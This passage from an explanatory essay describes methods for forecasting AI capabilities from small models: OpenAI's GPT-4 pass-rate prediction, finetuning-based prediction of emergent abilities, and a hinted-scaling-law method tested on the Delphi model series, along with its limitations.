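OpenAI did this before it finished training GPT-4. Using models with at most a thousandth of the compute, it predicted how GPT-4 would do on problems from the set of 164 Python functions that it had used to test Codex. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the relation as:

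−average of ln(pass rate) = α × *C*<sup>−*k*</sup>

Here *C* is training compute, and OpenAI estimated α and *k* from the small models. Because of the logarithm, a rise from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 40% to 80%, so a problem helps to fit the curve even if a small model solves it only once in a thousand attempts, but not if the model never solves it. OpenAI sorted the problems into groups by difficulty. Its published prediction for one group was very close, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

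In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues used small models that still scored at the level of guessing on a task to predict whether larger models would be able to do it. They trained the small models further on examples of the task and found that with more examples, the ability appeared in smaller models. They measured how the model size at which the ability appeared changed with the number of examples, then extrapolated to models given almost none. In some cases this correctly predicted whether models with up to four times as much compute would have the ability, which is about a year's warning at recent rates of growth.

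van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, help the small models during the test instead. They show a model part of a worked solution, either by cutting it off early or by hiding some of its words, or let a stronger model influence each word of the answer. Accuracy then follows a simple curve:

accuracy = max(*F*, *L* + (*A* − *L*) × σ(β<sub>1</sub>*C* + β<sub>2</sub>*H* + β<sub>3</sub>))

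Here *C* is the logarithm of model size or compute, *H* is the amount of help, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. *F* is the score of models that can't do the task, and *L* and *A* are the lower and upper limits of the curve. If β<sub>1</sub> is 2 and β<sub>2</sub> is 6, showing half the solution (*H* = 0.5) adds 3 inside the brackets, the same as one and a half orders of magnitude of compute. The researchers fit the curve to small models with different amounts of help, then set *H* to zero to predict a large model's score on the ordinary test.

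The new method was tested on Delphi, a series of language models trained with between 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Without help, the models scored near zero on a set of school mathematics problems until training compute reached about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Using models trained with at most 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and help from a stronger model, the method predicted the largest model's score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same smaller models gave a prediction 13 points too low.

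Across five families of models and three benchmarks, predicting from partial solutions instead of using the ordinary method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The ordinary method can fail badly when the only scores available are near zero. Applied to the two smallest models in one family, it predicted that the largest would get almost everything right on a mathematics exam, but that model scored 12%. Predictions from partial solutions were off by 3 points.

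Luck in training still affects forecast accuracy. On Delphi, the average error was 3.3 points when the researchers trained most model sizes several times with different random seeds, but 10.2 points when they used only one run per size. Frontier developers can rarely afford to repeat even their medium-sized runs.

Going from 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP is a thousandfold increase, the same increase in compute that Besiroglu assigned to one unlock. At recent growth rates, a forecast across that range would give more than four years' warning. But the largest Delphi model used less compute than GPT-3, and the researchers chose their formula after seeing how the whole series behaved. OpenAI's test was stricter in that respect, because the company made its forecast before GPT-4 was finished.

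The curve also describes only models trained in one way. Reasoning models came from a change in training that nobody could have predicted from a curve fitted to earlier language models. The method requires a benchmark with worked solutions, and nobody has one for choosing a research direction or running an office for a year. For agents, van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying the first part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish the task. This could help predict coherence over long tasks if a person or a stronger model has already completed them.
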